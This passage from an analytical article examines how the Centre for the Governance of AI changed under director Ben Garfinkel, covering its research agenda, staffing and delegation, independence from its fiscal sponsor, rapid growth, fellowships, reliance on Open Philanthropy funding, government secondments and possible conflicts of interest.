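Garfinkel's interests only partly match the new portfolio. Besides AI security and forecasting, he has studied the causes of war, but GovAI's research on that subject dwindled under him. In 2020 he also questioned the idea that economic history points to an explosion of growth. On this view, the growth rate had long risen in proportion to the size of the world economy. If that continued, each doubling of output would take half as long as the one before, and output would become infinite within a finite time. Still, in November 2026 GovAI's home page featured work on a related idea, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI would compress years of progress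 into months.

Garfinkel's influence is most plausible in GovAI's approach to threat modelling. GovAI wrote that its new threat modelling team would "empirically ground and assess claims about AI risk", which closely matches his complaint about abstractions and toy examples. The team's focus may also reflect demand from AI companies, which needed empirical estimates of risk regardless of who ran GovAI. The team started in 2025, more than three years after Garfinkel became director and soon after AI companies had promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

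### The agenda in late 2026

The portfolio kept changing while Garfinkel remained in charge. In 2025, after a new administration had taken office in Washington, GovAI's researchers wrote about exports of American AI, how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. (They found the total costs similar.)

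By late November 2026, GovAI said that most of its work concerned the implications of general-purpose AI for security and the economy. It listed eight areas: threat modelling, risk management in AI companies, economics, the regulation of frontier AI, geopolitics and military applications, the adoption of AI by armed forces and governments, technical governance, and "frontier research" on ideas that are still speculative. Under regulation, it now also asked which existing rules governments might need to amend or remove.

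Two of the eight areas return to subjects from Dafoe's time in a more practical form. In 2021 Ding and Dafoe used the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly but slowly. Steckler (2026), a Research Scholar at GovAI on a one-year visiting post, wrote about what the Pentagon should do now. He warned that cutting its capacity to test AI systems could endanger soldiers and discourage the adoption it wanted, because soldiers and commanders will not rely on systems they do not trust.

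## How management, funding and public role changed under Garfinkel

When GovAI relaunched in October 2021, its core team had ten members, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, and one of them ran operations. In November 2026, its team page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates and the board. Of these, 27 held research posts, including 16 visitors, mostly on one-year terms. The other 33 managed, hired, edited or kept the organisation running. Garfinkel, Anderljung, Trager and Dreksler were the only members of the original ten still there.

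### How the director's duties passed to others

At the relaunch, GovAI advertised for a chief of staff who would report only to the director and serve as the organisation's "central node". It wrote that the director was then handling most of the role's duties. Georg Arndt, a former project manager at FHI, now holds the post. He helps Garfinkel with day-to-day decisions and manages the non-research staff. At first the role took less work off Garfinkel than GovAI had hoped, because from the summer of 2023 the chief of staff also had to cover operations until GovAI hired Ryan Fugate to run them.

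Garfinkel stayed in charge of research for longer. Emma Bluemke spent about two years as research manager and set up many of GovAI's research procedures, but Garfinkel was still responsible for "overseeing its research" in the May 2024 staff list. His job description in the next annual report omits that phrase. By then GovAI had expanded Anderljung's job from running the policy team to directing all policy and research, and had replaced the policy team with looser groups organised by topic.

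GovAI soon brought back formal teams. In 2025 it set up a risk management team under Jonas Freund, who had led the 2023 expert survey under his earlier name, Jonas Schuett. Luca Righetti started a threat modelling team and later handed it to John Halstead to do more hands-on biosecurity work himself. Research managers took over much of the supervision. GovAI's *Aquila Hassan* describes one such job, which covers hiring visiting researchers, overseeing their professional development, arranging government placements and handling compliance for policy work. GovAI had five research managers by November 2026.

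The largest change at the top came in 2026, when Halstead became Director of Research and Anderljung became Principal Researcher. Halstead had joined GovAI as a Research Scholar and risen quickly, taking a longer-term research post in 2025 and leading threat modelling by the start of 2026. GovAI's *John Halstead* lists his training as political philosophy and his interests as AI misuse and the use of cost-benefit analysis in AI policy. Anderljung appears to have moved from management to research. Halstead's title doesn't include policy, and in November GovAI had yet to fill the new post of Head of US Policy.

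Garfinkel has delegated much of his work but kept the final say. He has also taken on new duties as GovAI has grown. In 2026 GovAI advertised for a second chief of staff, for Washington, who would report to Garfinkel and act as his "right hand" there. Operations has had three heads since 2024: Fugate, Abraham Rowe and Katherine Gilmore.

### The fiscal sponsor and the separation of 2024

For almost three years after it left Oxford, GovAI had no legal entity of its own. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement of that name, became its fiscal sponsor, holding GovAI's money and taking legal responsibility for it. A sponsor spares a new organisation much of the work of running payroll, accounts and contracts. GovAI called the arrangement "temporary" in 2021, but it lasted until 2024, by which time the sponsor was Effective Ventures. In 2023 GovAI spent $1.1 million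 of its $3.9 million on overheads, but did not specify how much of this went to the sponsor.

GovAI expected independence to make it easier to build a global presence and work closely with partners. It set up an American charity as its parent organisation, although its office was then in Oxford, and a British nonprofit company that the charity wholly controls. The formal board that replaced the advisers in 2024 oversees the charity. The British company's own board consisted of Toby Ord and two GovAI employees, so it provided little independent check on management.

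GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024, partly because the separation meant taking over work that Effective Ventures had done. In 2025 it completed its first audit, of its 2024 accounts, and it has since hired a general counsel.

### Growth

GovAI has grown quickly on every measure it publishes.

| Year | Full-time staff at year's end | Spending | Seasonal Fellows | Fellowship applications |
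|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 12 | – |
| 2023 | about 20 | $3.9 million | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 30 | $6.07 million | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9 million | 81 | 18,000 |
| 2026 | 60 people listed in November | – | more than 100 | – |

The 2026 staff figure is a count of names and may include part-time staff. Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report gives 74 fellows for 2025, but the 125% increase GovAI reported elsewhere in the same report matches 81.

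Spending almost doubled in 2025, while the number of staff rose by a third. Facilities and equipment account for part of the difference. Their cost roughly quadrupled, from about $0.6 million in 2024 (about 10% of the budget) to about $2.4 million in 2025 (about 20%), partly because of the one-off expense of fitting out a new London office. Payments to fellows, whose number more than doubled, count as staff costs.

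### The fellowships

The Seasonal Fellowship began with four fellows and little structure. Fellows now spend three months on a supervised research project and attend seminars and question-and-answer sessions with experts. GovAI ran two rounds in London in 2025 and its first in Washington that October. In 2026 it added an "applied track" for people who want to work in fields such as communications, operations or fundraising.

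Applications rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024. There were about 28 applications for each place in 2023, about 270 in 2024 and about 220 in 2025. GovAI attributes the rise to growing interest in AI governance, and says that more applicants are now mid-career or later. No change in GovAI's management could plausibly have increased applications so much so quickly, though broader advertising may have helped. GovAI did control the number of places, and it exceeded its 2025 target of a little over 60.

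The results are harder to judge. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. In a 2024 survey, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But GovAI picks its fellows from a very large pool, and many would probably have done well anyway. Neither figure is based on a comparison with similar applicants who were turned away.

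The programme supplies GovAI with staff. Lennart Heim went from fellow to Research Scholar to staff researcher within two years. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features at least four people who had become Research Scholars by November. The Research Scholar programme has grown more slowly, from 14 people in 2024 to 15 in 2025, with a target of 18 to 20 for 2026.

GovAI has also begun to help people found organisations. It now offers a one-year salaried "Entrepreneur-in-Residence" post, with $150,000 in seed money from partner funders. Trajectory Labs, an earlier venture by GovAI alumni, builds safety tests and training environments for frontier AI companies.

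### Reliance on one funder

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 to pay for its first years outside Oxford. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been its largest funder. It listed ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totaling $13.0 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million, bringing the total to at least $15.8 million.

The grants from 2023 onwards total about $12.7 million, while GovAI spent $21.9 million from 2023 to 2025. The comparison is rough, since some of the money was for later years and earlier grants may have paid for part of the spending. But it is consistent with GovAI's statement in 2024 that a new commitment from Open Philanthropy would cover most of its expenses for two years.

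About four-fifths of the $15.8 million was for general support, which leaves GovAI free to choose its projects. This limits the funder's influence over any particular paper, but GovAI is still under pressure to secure the next grant, especially when grants are short. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* (2024), for example, provides $400,000 over two years. The funder still had other ties to GovAI after its employee Ajeya Cotra left the advisory board, since Coefficient Giving has proposed projects for fellows on the applied track.

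GovAI has said for years that it wants to depend less on a few donors. In its report for 2023, it expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and a year later it expected to hire one in 2025. No one on its November 2026 team page has a fundraising title. Its other donors include Longview Philanthropy, which advises people on large donations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn donates. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* puts that fund's 2025 grant at $756,000, most of it from a pledge to match other donations.

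GovAI also continued to take anonymous donations after the forum commenter ofer questioned one in January 2022. It thanked one anonymous donor in its report for 2023 and "several" in the next. Neither report included its earlier assurance that the money came from outside the AI industry. Its ban on company funding should exclude the most obvious conflicts, but does not cover wealthy individuals who own shares in those companies.

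### From research community to think tank

In 2021 GovAI said it was building a "global research community, dedicated to helping humanity navigate the transition" to advanced AI, with plans that included an annual conference and student research prizes. It now calls itself a think tank that helps decision-makers in government and industry with the same transition. In a June 2026 notice for a course on American policy, GovAI (2026) wrote that its mission had "stayed the same throughout". However, its description now refers to helping decision-makers rather than humanity, and building a research community is no longer its stated purpose.

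GovAI's work moved in the same direction. In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it announced new work on what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years. As the British government prepared for the first global AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, GovAI wrote memos for officials and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July, Garfinkel and Heim published suggestions for the summit, including that it might be a rare chance to bring China into global AI governance. GovAI also gave remarks at the event. In its own account, GovAI does not identify a decision that its advice changed.

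These temporary placements, or secondments, became a regular part of GovAI's work. Staff have also gone to the UK's AI Security Institute and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Two staff members at the OECD supported a unit that studies possible futures. Secondments give governments expertise they are short of, and GovAI's researchers learn what officials can use. They also make GovAI less of an outside observer, since its staff may help carry out policies that their colleagues study.

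Anderljung had the most formal role. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* records that he had earlier advised the British Cabinet Office on how to regulate AI. In 2024 he became a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which details how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. He worked on the models that pose "systemic risk". Helping to write the code gave him more direct influence on rules for AI companies than a research paper could. Other GovAI staff advised the European Commission's research centre on which models the Act covers.

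### London and Washington

GovAI moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025 to be closer to policymakers and other organisations and to recruit from a larger pool. The new office also gave it room for events. In November 2025 it hosted a discussion of the two years since the Bletchley summit. The speakers included the British minister for AI, a Google DeepMind scientist, an Anthropic policy specialist and Jade Leung, who was by then advising the prime minister.

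GovAI took longer to establish itself in Washington. It had sent comments to American agencies and joined a government consortium on AI safety in January 2024, but it wrote that it spent "comparatively less time" on American policymakers that year. It ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and opened an office there in 2026. It describes its American programmes as bipartisan, and its website mentions alumni who have worked at the Department of War and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

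Garfinkel's public tone changed too. His note in the report for 2023 focused on risks, including a warning by the heads of AI companies that future systems could threaten human survival. Two years later, he asked first how decision-makers could get valuable AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely, and second how they could protect the public. This may reflect a change in his views, but it also suited an organisation that was trying to get a new administration in Washington to listen to it.

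### Advice to AI companies

GovAI now counts the companies among the institutions it serves. It has given some of them feedback on their safety frameworks, and in November 2024 it organised a conference on these frameworks with the AI Security Institute. About 100 people from companies, universities and civil society attended, and researchers presented 51 papers. GovAI also offers "bespoke analysis" to governments and the private sector. Companies appear not to pay for this, given GovAI's policy on company funding, but outsiders cannot read or criticise advice that stays private.

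People move between GovAI and the companies as well. Le Roux left in 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, and Bluemke later joined Anthropic too. Former fellows work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. GovAI presents such jobs as a success of its talent programmes. A company may well behave better if more of its staff understand AI governance, but a researcher who hopes to work there has a reason to criticise it less.

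The safeguards that GovAI adopted after ofer's objection in 2021 are poorly suited to conflicts of interest that involve private advice or researchers' career hopes. These conflicts may arise long before there is a decision for anyone to recuse themselves from.

### Who represents GovAI in public

GovAI's public profile depended more on its director under Dafoe than under Garfinkel. Its 2021 report lists ten essays, talks and other public contributions, and Dafoe took part in three of them, more than anyone else. He had also co-written papers that led to articles in the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*.

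Under Garfinkel, others have been more prominent. GovAI's report for 2023 lists five opinion articles. Anderljung co-wrote three, Heim and Korinek two each, and Garfinkel none. Korinek submitted testimony to a US Senate forum on AI and jobs, while Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers in Washington. Sam Manning wrote or co-wrote all the 2025 pieces that GovAI lists as published in outside magazines, which covered export policy and how to share the wealth from AI. Alan Chan is the contributor from GovAI to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

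These lists record what staff wrote and did, not how often journalists quoted them, but they fit the way GovAI works. The organisation tells applicants that its "researchers do their own policy engagement", so an official who wants to know about data centres or AI agents will usually deal with the person who studied them. Garfinkel still speaks for GovAI in its annual reports and has written about the international AI summits, but the organisation no longer needs its director to be its best-known researcher.
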